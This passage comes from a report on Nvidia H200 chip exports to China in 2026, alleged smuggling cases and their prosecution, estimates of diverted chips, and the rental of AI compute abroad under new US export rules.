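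Memory was scarce, and in a letter of January 14, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), pointed out that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all expected the shortage to last through 2026. He welcomed the requirement to protect American supply but doubted that exporters could meet it, because any HBM3E in a chip for China was memory that an American customer could have used. This argument is strong for new production but weaker for the 700,000 chips in stock, which already contained their memory, although American companies could have bought those chips too.

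The question of whether Nvidia could sign the certificate became moot when Chinese customs officials blocked H200 shipments in mid-January. Makers of parts such as circuit boards stopped work, and by early March Nvidia had stopped production for China and was shifting the capacity at TSMC to Rubin. Exame's *Nvidia paralisa fabricação de chips H200 para China e tem nova estratégia* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that 250,000 H200s were ready for sale and that restarting supply would take about three months. Rubin chips need a newer manufacturing process than the H200, so TSMC could not switch between them on the same production line without converting equipment or reassigning packaging capacity.

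Less than two weeks later, on March 17, Huang said that Nvidia had orders from Chinese customers and was restarting production. "Our supply chain is getting fired up," Huang told reporters, according to Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026). Neither Nvidia nor TSMC has said how many H200s they made after that.

### Permission from two governments

The Chinese government was also cautious, because its officials feared that imports would take customers from Chinese chip designers, none of which had a chip to match the H200. In December 2025 officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many chips the companies needed. One proposal would have made companies buy Chinese chips in a set proportion to their H200 purchases.

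China then permitted purchases only intermittently. In January, the same month customs officials blocked shipments, the government allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). In March, Reuters' sources said the government had issued licences for many customers. Kanchwala's *Nvidia Fires Up H200 AI Chip Production for China* (2026) adds that China would keep the chips out of government agencies, the armed forces, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies.

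Yet Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips by mid-May. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), another Reuters report, said that the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. They could buy directly from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. But Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from their government. One source said the pullback was partly due to changes on the American side, but could not specify them.

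Reports differ on how many chips each buyer could purchase. Reuters' sources gave a limit of 75,000 in May, while James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, gave 100,000 in August. BIS may have raised the limit, or one of the figures may be wrong. Ten buyers could purchase a total of 750,000 or 1 million chips, at most half of what Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

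China's limit was tighter. In July, officials told companies that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s to train models but should favour Chinese chips for running them. CNA cites a report in The Information that the approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Using Nvidia chips mainly for training makes technical sense, because Chinese designers find it harder to match Nvidia in training than in running models. The policy also reserved the market for running models, which grows as more people use them, for Chinese chipmakers.

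The first H200s reached Chinese customers in August, under import permits that the Chinese government granted case by case. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* on August 28 that Nvidia still forecast no revenue from the Chinese data-centre market. The company had good reason to be careful, because it had announced a restart in March and then waited five months for a delivery.

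James also reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That condition is hard to meet under the American rule, because BIS reviews licence applications for Chinese companies' data centres in most other countries with a presumption of denial. Hong Kong is the obvious place that satisfies both governments. It has its own customs system, so chips can enter without clearing mainland customs, and BIS has treated it as part of China since 2020, so an exporter can ship there under a licence for China.

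### The Hong Kong stockpile

By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in a Reuters story carried by CNA. Several large internet companies had each brought in about 10,000 in the previous few months, but the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports.

According to estimates in ChinaTalk, all the A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold in China come to about 378,000 H100-equivalents. The chips stockpiled in Hong Kong would add 600,000. If the estimate is right, the Chinese government was holding back more computing power than Nvidia had legally sold to China in the previous three years.

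Nvidia's accounts suggest that it had not yet sold most of these chips. In the quarter that ended on October 25, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. At $27,000 each, that would pay for about 89,000 H200s, whereas 600,000 would cost $16.2 billion. Financial Express (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products and that Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately, so the number of H200s could be lower. Nvidia may still have owned most of the stockpile, or it may have been waiting for Chinese approval before recording the sales. Reuters' two sources may also have overestimated the number of chips.

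It is also unclear when TSMC made the chips. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in December 2025 but only 250,000 ready for sale in March. If the March and November figures are both right and count the same thing, at least 350,000 of the chips in Hong Kong came from production or other stocks after March. TSMC would have needed about 6,000 wafers to make that many. If they were newly made, the restart used a modest amount of capacity and a lot of scarce memory on chips that ended up in storage.

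The tariff made the delay more expensive. If all 600,000 chips passed through the United States at a value of $27,000 each, the importers owed about $4 billion in duty. They could not reclaim it if China turned the chips away.

### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on November 17 that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China and had left them out of its forecast. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that she did not say whether the halt was permanent.

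The stockpile is the simplest explanation for the halt. With 600,000 chips waiting for import permits, Nvidia had little reason to pay duty on more. But political opposition to the trade had also grown in Washington. On November 16 BIS issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad, and members of Congress from both parties were pressing Nvidia over Chinese access to its products. On the day of the halt, Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* adds that Chinese officials had warned the United States a week earlier against further restrictions on chip exports.

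Nvidia could afford to stop these sales, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter. Its August forecast of $108 billion assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China, so Nvidia would have beaten the forecast without them. Losing these chips matters more to Chinese developers, who have no domestic chip as good for training large models.

As of early December 2026, Nvidia had not announced a resumption. The January rule still allows it to apply for licences, and its halt does not determine what will happen to the chips already in Hong Kong. If they arrived under valid licences for approved buyers, it is mainly up to the Chinese government whether they enter the mainland. Companies that cannot get an import permit have turned to intermediaries. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000)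 for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

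## Servers diverted through third countries

Intermediaries were diverting banned Nvidia chips to China under false declarations well before the H200 licences. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, nearly three times the computing power of all the H20s that Nvidia sold there legally. The estimate rests mainly on allegations that no court has yet tested, so the true figure could be less than half or more than twice as large.

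### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro confirmed the same day that all three had worked for it (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). The company put Liaw and Chang on leave and stopped working with Sun.

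According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the scheme depended on a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly had its executives order servers as if for their own use, and the group prepared false documents for Supermicro's compliance staff. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, which sent them on to customers in China. If the account is right, many of the processors left Taiwan as chips, returned inside servers and left again for Southeast Asia.

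Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They specifically say that at least $510 million worth reached China, a figure that covers only late April to mid-May 2025. In the indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, they also allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China.

Each defendant faced three conspiracy charges, the most serious of which carries up to 20 years in prison. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, as Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported. According to Fortune (2026), the court has since moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang has not appeared in court.

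Sun pleaded guilty on October 8. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027. A jury may still acquit Liaw, since the plea settles only Sun's guilt, but the plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme. Supermicro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

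### Cases in Texas, California and Taiwan

In a smaller Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, have already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export charges involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the local US attorney called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case. The shipments ran from October 2024 to May 2025, and prosecutors traced more than $50 million of the funding to companies and individuals with ties to China.

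Much of the hardware never reached China. The US attorney said investigators had stopped about $100 million worth from leaving the United States, which leaves some $60 million. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China. That is about $34,000 a chip, a normal price for an H100, so the two figures are consistent.

Federal agents in California arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, on October 1, 2026. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that the servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore, where American companies could sell such chips without a licence, and that false paperwork hid their final destination. Lui faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling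 and conspiracy to launder money. He had not entered a plea when his arrest was first reported.

In one order described in the indictment, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million and shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, the price was about $35,000 a chip, and at that price $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 H100s. The Los Angeles Times names the Chinese government as the buyer, but a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times mentions only buyers in China. Government purchases would be much more serious, so that detail should wait for confirmation in court.

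On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought charges over illegal exports of servers containing a newer chip, the B300. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine defendants, including one person from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. At eight chips per server, the 74 servers held 592 chips, equivalent to about 1,400 H100s, since the B300 is about as fast as the B200 in 8-bit arithmetic.

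The quantity is small, but the case matters because of who the defendants are. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" responsible for authorising the release of the chips, and want the maximum sentence of five years for that manager and three others. Nvidia says it is working with the Taiwanese authorities. Supermicro says its cooperation led to the arrests of its two employees, who have since left the company. In Manhattan, prosecutors accuse Supermicro insiders of deceiving their own compliance department, and the Keelung charges suggest that a chip designer's checks can fail in the same way.

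Other prosecutions involve attempts that may not have moved any chips. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses three people of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*).

### Megaspeed and the gap of 50,000 chips

The second-largest suspected diversion, which involves Megaspeed, has not led to charges. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023 that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 it had imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia processors (GPUs). When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

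That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, but the gap does not show where they went. The two counts may cover different dates or sites, and some chips may have been in storage or in transit. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had all inspected its sites without finding illicit transfers, as The Business Times reported in *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The ministry later rejected that account, telling the newspaper that its visits were routine and had cleared nobody (*Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

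Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Police found insufficient evidence that Huang, a former director of Megaspeed, had committed an offence over those declarations. They were still investigating the company and six other people in November 2026.

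That month the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. The company now needs a licence to receive American exports, and The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* says the department is likely to refuse one. A listing requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs. The inventory could settle most of the question if the firm publishes serial numbers and locations that outsiders can check.

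### Why Nvidia struggles to stop diversion and TSMC cannot see it

An H100 for a data centre in Malaysia is identical to one that will end up in Shenzhen. During the period these cases cover, a sale to Malaysia needed no licence unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. (BIS's rule of November 2026 introduces a licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion.) The first sale is part of the crime if the buyer already plans to send the server on to China, but lawful if the buyer decides to do so a year later. The order, invoice and delivery look the same in both cases.

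Nvidia often knows the final customer only through a server maker, so its main safeguards are reviewing orders and visiting sites. According to a document from the Keelung prosecutors, buyers of more than eight high-end servers must receive an on-site check. But a visit shows only where a server is that day, and the owner can move it afterwards. Epoch AI's list of diverted chips includes 2,400 that a broker supplied in a $120 million order. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send its own staff to inspect the installation.

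Inspectors can also be deceived. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants prepared thousands of non-working replica servers for an August 2025 audit by the manufacturer. They allegedly reused some for a Commerce Department inspection when the real servers were already in China. An inspector who only counts boxes can miss such replicas, but switching on a sample of the machines would probably expose them.

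Nvidia can also apply pressure by refusing to support chips that it did not knowingly sell. Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, reports Nvidia's argument that diverted servers often do not last long because they get no official support or software updates. ChinaTalk doubts how much of this hardware is usable in large clusters, though it leaves open whether other engineers can repair it. Buyers seem less worried. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices are 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges, and few companies would pay that much for servers they expected to fail soon.

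Nvidia also earns the same revenue from a diverted chip as from any other, so it has less reason than a regulator to investigate a customer who pays on time. That doesn't make Nvidia complicit, and the company risks heavy penalties and tighter rules if its chips keep turning up in China.

TSMC sees far less, because its customer is Nvidia, which designed the chip and is buying it. A foundry's checks can catch a company that orders dies on behalf of a hidden customer, as Sophgo did with dies that ended up in Huawei's chips. But in a diversion case, the false statement comes several sales later, when the die is already inside a server. TSMC often makes the die before the server has a buyer. It could keep its silicon out of diverted servers only by making fewer chips for Nvidia, which would also hurt every other customer.

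### Estimating diversion from known cases

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of diverted chips. The first starts with chips that left the legitimate supply chain. Epoch AI used court documents and press investigations to list 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out shipments known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
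| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Ten others | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

The ten smaller cases range from 10,000 chips down to a college student's six A100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up 89% of the total, but both estimates are uncertain. The Supermicro estimate assumes that everything Company-1 bought went to China, and the Megaspeed estimate assumes that all of the company's unaccounted-for chips did. If Epoch AI had counted only the $510 million of Supermicro servers for which prosecutors give dates, its estimate for that case would fall from 141,000 chips to about 29,000.

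The conversion rate is also slightly high. The totals imply that one B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, but the ratio of their published 8-bit speeds is about 2.3. Using 2.3 would lower the sum to about 264,000, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

Epoch AI next allows for allegations that are false or exaggerated. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also takes the reporting in general to be about 80% accurate. Taking the middle of each range gives a rough idea of the result:

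(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

The last step accounts for undetected diversion by dividing by the detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that appears in the known cases. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, based on research that puts detection rates at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It reasons that chip smuggling is more like fraud than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch one company can go back through its earlier orders.

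| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

The full model, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for every uncertain quantity, gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the simplified version produces almost the same range, so this assumption accounts for most of the uncertainty. There is little direct evidence about the detection rate, and Epoch AI gives its range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

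The 25% figure may be too low. A $2.5 billion scheme leaves far more traces than a student with six chips, so the known cases probably include a larger share of the big schemes than of the small ones. Dividing the entire total by 25% therefore gives too high an estimate, unless other schemes on that scale remain hidden. But cases take a long time to surface. The Earthmade charges became public five months after Epoch AI published its estimate, and about two years after the last of the alleged shipments. Those shipments would add at most about 3% to the list.

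### Estimating diversion from sellers in China

The second estimate starts with sales inside China. Selling these chips is not illegal there, so sellers advertise and talk to reporters. In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

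Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, and generally 204 to 12,000 chips for each of them, ranges that it took from an earlier study. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ranges this wide, the middle values are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips:

75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips a year

Some companies arrange their own imports without these sellers, so Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the figure to about 146,000. The sales volume is the least certain number in the estimate, because its upper limit is almost 60 times its lower one. Sellers may exaggerate to impress a customer, and several may be offering the same shipment.

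Sales of smuggled chips appear to have risen while the H20 was banned. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, and that the B200 was the most sought-after and the most widely available. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion represents about 24,000 chips, with the computing power of about 44,000 H100s.

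Over the three months of the ban, that comes to about 15,000 H100-equivalents a month. Nvidia had been selling H20s in China at about the same rate, or 224,000 H100-equivalents in roughly 15 months. Smugglers may have replaced the lost processing power almost completely, though not the H20's large and fast memory. But the ban did not cause all of the smuggled sales. Smugglers were already active before it, and Nvidia was quickly increasing B200 production.

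From the sellers' side, Epoch AI estimates a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two estimates agree reasonably well but are not fully independent. Supermicro's servers come up repeatedly in the *Financial Times* investigation, so some of the chips reporters saw on sale may be the ones in the indictment.

### The combined figure and its rivals

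Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from both, giving more weight to the one based on cases. The result has a median of 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The case-based estimate has a median of 530,000 and the other has a median of 700,000, so a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. The combined median is higher because both estimates include a small chance of a very large total, and averaging the draws lets those extreme values raise the median.

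Averaging also narrows the interval, putting its lower end at 290,000, which is above the lower end of either original estimate. That makes sense if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated and partly cancel out. If one method is wrong, or both rely on the same mistaken reports, the range should be wider. It is safer to treat 200,000 as possible than to take 290,000 as a minimum.

Two earlier estimates came out lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, for a total of 452,000. Epoch AI compares their medians with its own:

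| Period | Chips, CNAS and ChinaTalk | Chips, Epoch AI | H100-equivalents, CNAS and ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The columns don't add up exactly, partly because the median of a sum differs from the sum of the medians. Another mismatch is that ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100, whereas Epoch AI reads the CNAS model as saying that about a third were weaker A100s. Using 103,000 H100 equivalents for that year would make ChinaTalk's total about 415,000.

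Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100-equivalents, so about half of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, and ChinaTalk assumes fewer. The indictments and the *Financial Times* report support Epoch AI's assumption, since both describe large numbers of B200s.

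The general agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled the Chinese market in much the same way as CNAS. A single case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment. An acquittal in March 2027, or a convincing inventory from Megaspeed, could lower the estimates.

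If Epoch AI's central estimates are right, diversion used surprisingly little of TSMC's output. A B200 contains two processor dies and the older chips contain one each, so Epoch's mix of 466,000 chips would need about 590,000 dies. At 60 dies per wafer, that is roughly 10,000 wafers if every die worked, and more if some failed. The H20s took at least 25,000 wafers but supplied only about a third as much counted computing power as the diverted chips, because smugglers could move the strongest chips while Nvidia had to sell weakened ones.

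### Verifying where chips are

Soon after the Supermicro charges, Jacobs described proposed legislation that would require location-tracking technology in advanced chips and give Congress more power to review exports to rival countries. Industry leaders doubted that it would fully stop the trade.

Engineers can check a location without relying on satellite signals, which are weak indoors and fairly easy to fake. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the computer times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

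maximum distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways and cannot exceed the speed of light (300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2). Mainland China is farther than that, so the chip cannot be there. A slow response does not prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be slow. If a chip failed the test or stopped responding, inspectors would have a reason to visit, but not proof that anyone had smuggled it.

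A check of this kind would have made the alleged deception in the Supermicro case much harder, since a dummy server contains no chip that could sign the number. It would also work after the first delivery, when Nvidia's present checks are weakest. But it depends on the key staying secret, and it would not cover chips already in China that lack the feature. It also would not identify who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia would pass.

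Location checks could also damage legal sales. Chinese regulators raised suspicions that the H20 could be controlled remotely, and a legal requirement to track chips would strengthen those suspicions, even if the tracking system could only answer a timed message.

### Measures in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia

The prosecutors in Keelung used Taiwanese criminal law, so they did not have to wait for Washington to investigate or request extradition. But the maximum sentence they are seeking is five years, compared with 20 for the main charge in the Supermicro case. That may not deter everyone, since B300 servers sell for several hundred thousand dollars each and the mark-up in China is high.

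Singapore prosecutes people who lie to suppliers, though it does not enforce other countries' export controls. In November 2026 the Singapore Police Force announced more charges in a case about false statements to server suppliers (*Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that an executive charged that month is accused over purchases of 917 servers, which may contain Nvidia chips. Prosecutors in such a case have to prove the false statements, but not that the servers reached China.

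Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit from its trade ministry, under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, to export powerful American AI chips or ship them through the country. Importing them still requires no permit. Malaysia does not enforce American export controls, but re-exporting the chips without a permit is now an offence under its own law.

The permit requirement began in July 2025, which was late for the biggest suspected diversions. The Supermicro shipments that prosecutors date most precisely took place in April and May 2025. Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to trade records that *The New York Times* examined. If any of those chips left Malaysia before July 2025, the exporters did not need the permit, though false customs declarations would still have been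 illegal.

Malaysia stepped up enforcement only under pressure. On November 10, 2026, its trade minister said that the government had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix and had seen no evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. Three days later, the ministry said it was working with customs officials to find out whether the chips had left the country and was considering further measures. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that the country is cooperating with both Singapore and the United States. Malaysia has a lot to lose if Washington decides that its checks are inadequate. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for the country's planned data centres had stalled.

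## Chips rented abroad and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in another country can use the newest ones without importing anything or deceiving anyone. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that such rentals would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. US law appeared to allow these rentals until November 19, when a new rule began requiring licences for large ones in data centres outside the United States.

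### How a rental works

Suppose an AI company in Beijing wants to train a model on B200s in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A data centre operator with no Chinese owner buys and installs the servers. The Beijing company signs a contract to use 1,000 of the chips for three years. Its engineers log in over the internet, upload their program and training data, and start the run. When it ends, they download the finished model, which is a file of numbers.

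The file that holds a trained model is small compared with the computing needed to produce it. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry in about nine minutes. Once a model's file is in China, the company that trained it can run it on whatever chips it has there, including Huawei's. If the US government later cuts off the rental, the company loses access to the rented chips but keeps every model it has already trained on them.

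### Why export law left computing services alone

American export regulations cover goods, software and technology. When an operator in Johor rents out a chip, the chip stays in Johor and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. BIS advised in 2009 that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. Lawyers relied for years on that advice, which BIS wrote for cloud computing in general, long before one country's access to a few thousand chips seemed to matter for national security.

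The controls of October 2023 required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The phrase clearly covered a purchase by a Chinese company, but BIS did not say whether it also covered a Malaysian operator that bought chips to rent them to such a company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, none of them a leading economy, afterwards rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, partly because operators there were building data centres to serve customers in China.

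In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to limit the number of chips in such places. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers. The 18 close allies in the first tier could import almost freely. Most countries were in the second and faced national caps. China and other countries under a US arms embargo were in the third and could expect refusal. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rule was meant to reduce surplus computing power around the world so that less of it could end up serving China. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models.

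Companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS instead warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese customers was a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier who saw a red flag had to investigate. If the customer was an ordinary internet company, the supplier could reasonably conclude that the sale was lawful.

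### ByteDance, INF Tech and Alibaba

The figures are firmest for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, with INF Tech as the customer. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304 chips, equivalent to about 5,300 H100s. The owner was Indonesian and the chips were never meant to leave Indonesia, so the arrangement did not require a false declaration.

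In March 2026 the same newspaper reported that ByteDance planned to operate on a far larger scale, using about 500 such racks in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Those racks would hold 36,000 chips with the computing power of about 83,000 H100s, more than a third of what all the H20s sold in China provided. It is not public how many of the racks Aolani had installed before the rules changed.

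ByteDance also uses a large cluster in Johor that belongs to Oracle, an American cloud company. ChinaTalk calls this cluster the biggest variable in its estimate of rented computing power, and used a range because it could not find a count. It also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, but none would say.

There is no figure for the chips Alibaba rents abroad, but *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. Alibaba's cloud division also has six data centres of its own in Malaysia, but these may not contain controlled chips, since ordinary web hosting and online shopping don't need them.

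### Buying through an overseas subsidiary

A Chinese company could also have a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips. This would make little difference to its engineers in Beijing, but the seller has needed a licence for such sales since October 2023.

The retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule also caused confusion about the licence requirement for subsidiaries. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a think tank that wants tighter controls, argues that the Diffusion Rule contained this requirement, and that BIS stopped enforcing the rule without saying whether the requirement still applied. American firms may therefore have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries for more than a year. But the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, and Mondaq's summary from the time notes that BIS had announced no change to it. Exporters therefore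 had good reason to keep applying for licences, although the confusion gave less careful ones an excuse not to.

On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance stating that these sales did need a licence. It also let companies keep using, until further notice, chips they had already bought without one. FDD infers that illicit sales had taken place. BIS does not say so in the guidance, but it is unlikely to have made an allowance for such chips if it thought there were none. The allowance favoured subsidiaries that had taken the risk of buying early over those that had waited for a clear answer and could no longer buy any.

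The guidance dealt with sales to subsidiaries, so a subsidiary or its parent could still rent the same chips from an independent operator.

### Distance and data

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably cannot use rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay as signals travel between China and the data centre. A reader replied under the article, more convincingly, that latency should not be a barrier and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle.

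Johor is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. That delay would make training impractical if half of the chips were in Shenzhen and half in Johor. But a company that rents a whole cluster keeps the traffic between chips inside one site, so only the data, the instructions and the finished model have to cross the sea. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion word fragments, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. Uploading that much at 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 hours, compared with nearly two months for the training run.

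The delay also matters little when running a trained model. A user in Shenzhen would wait less than a tenth of a second longer for the first word of an answer that takes several seconds to generate.

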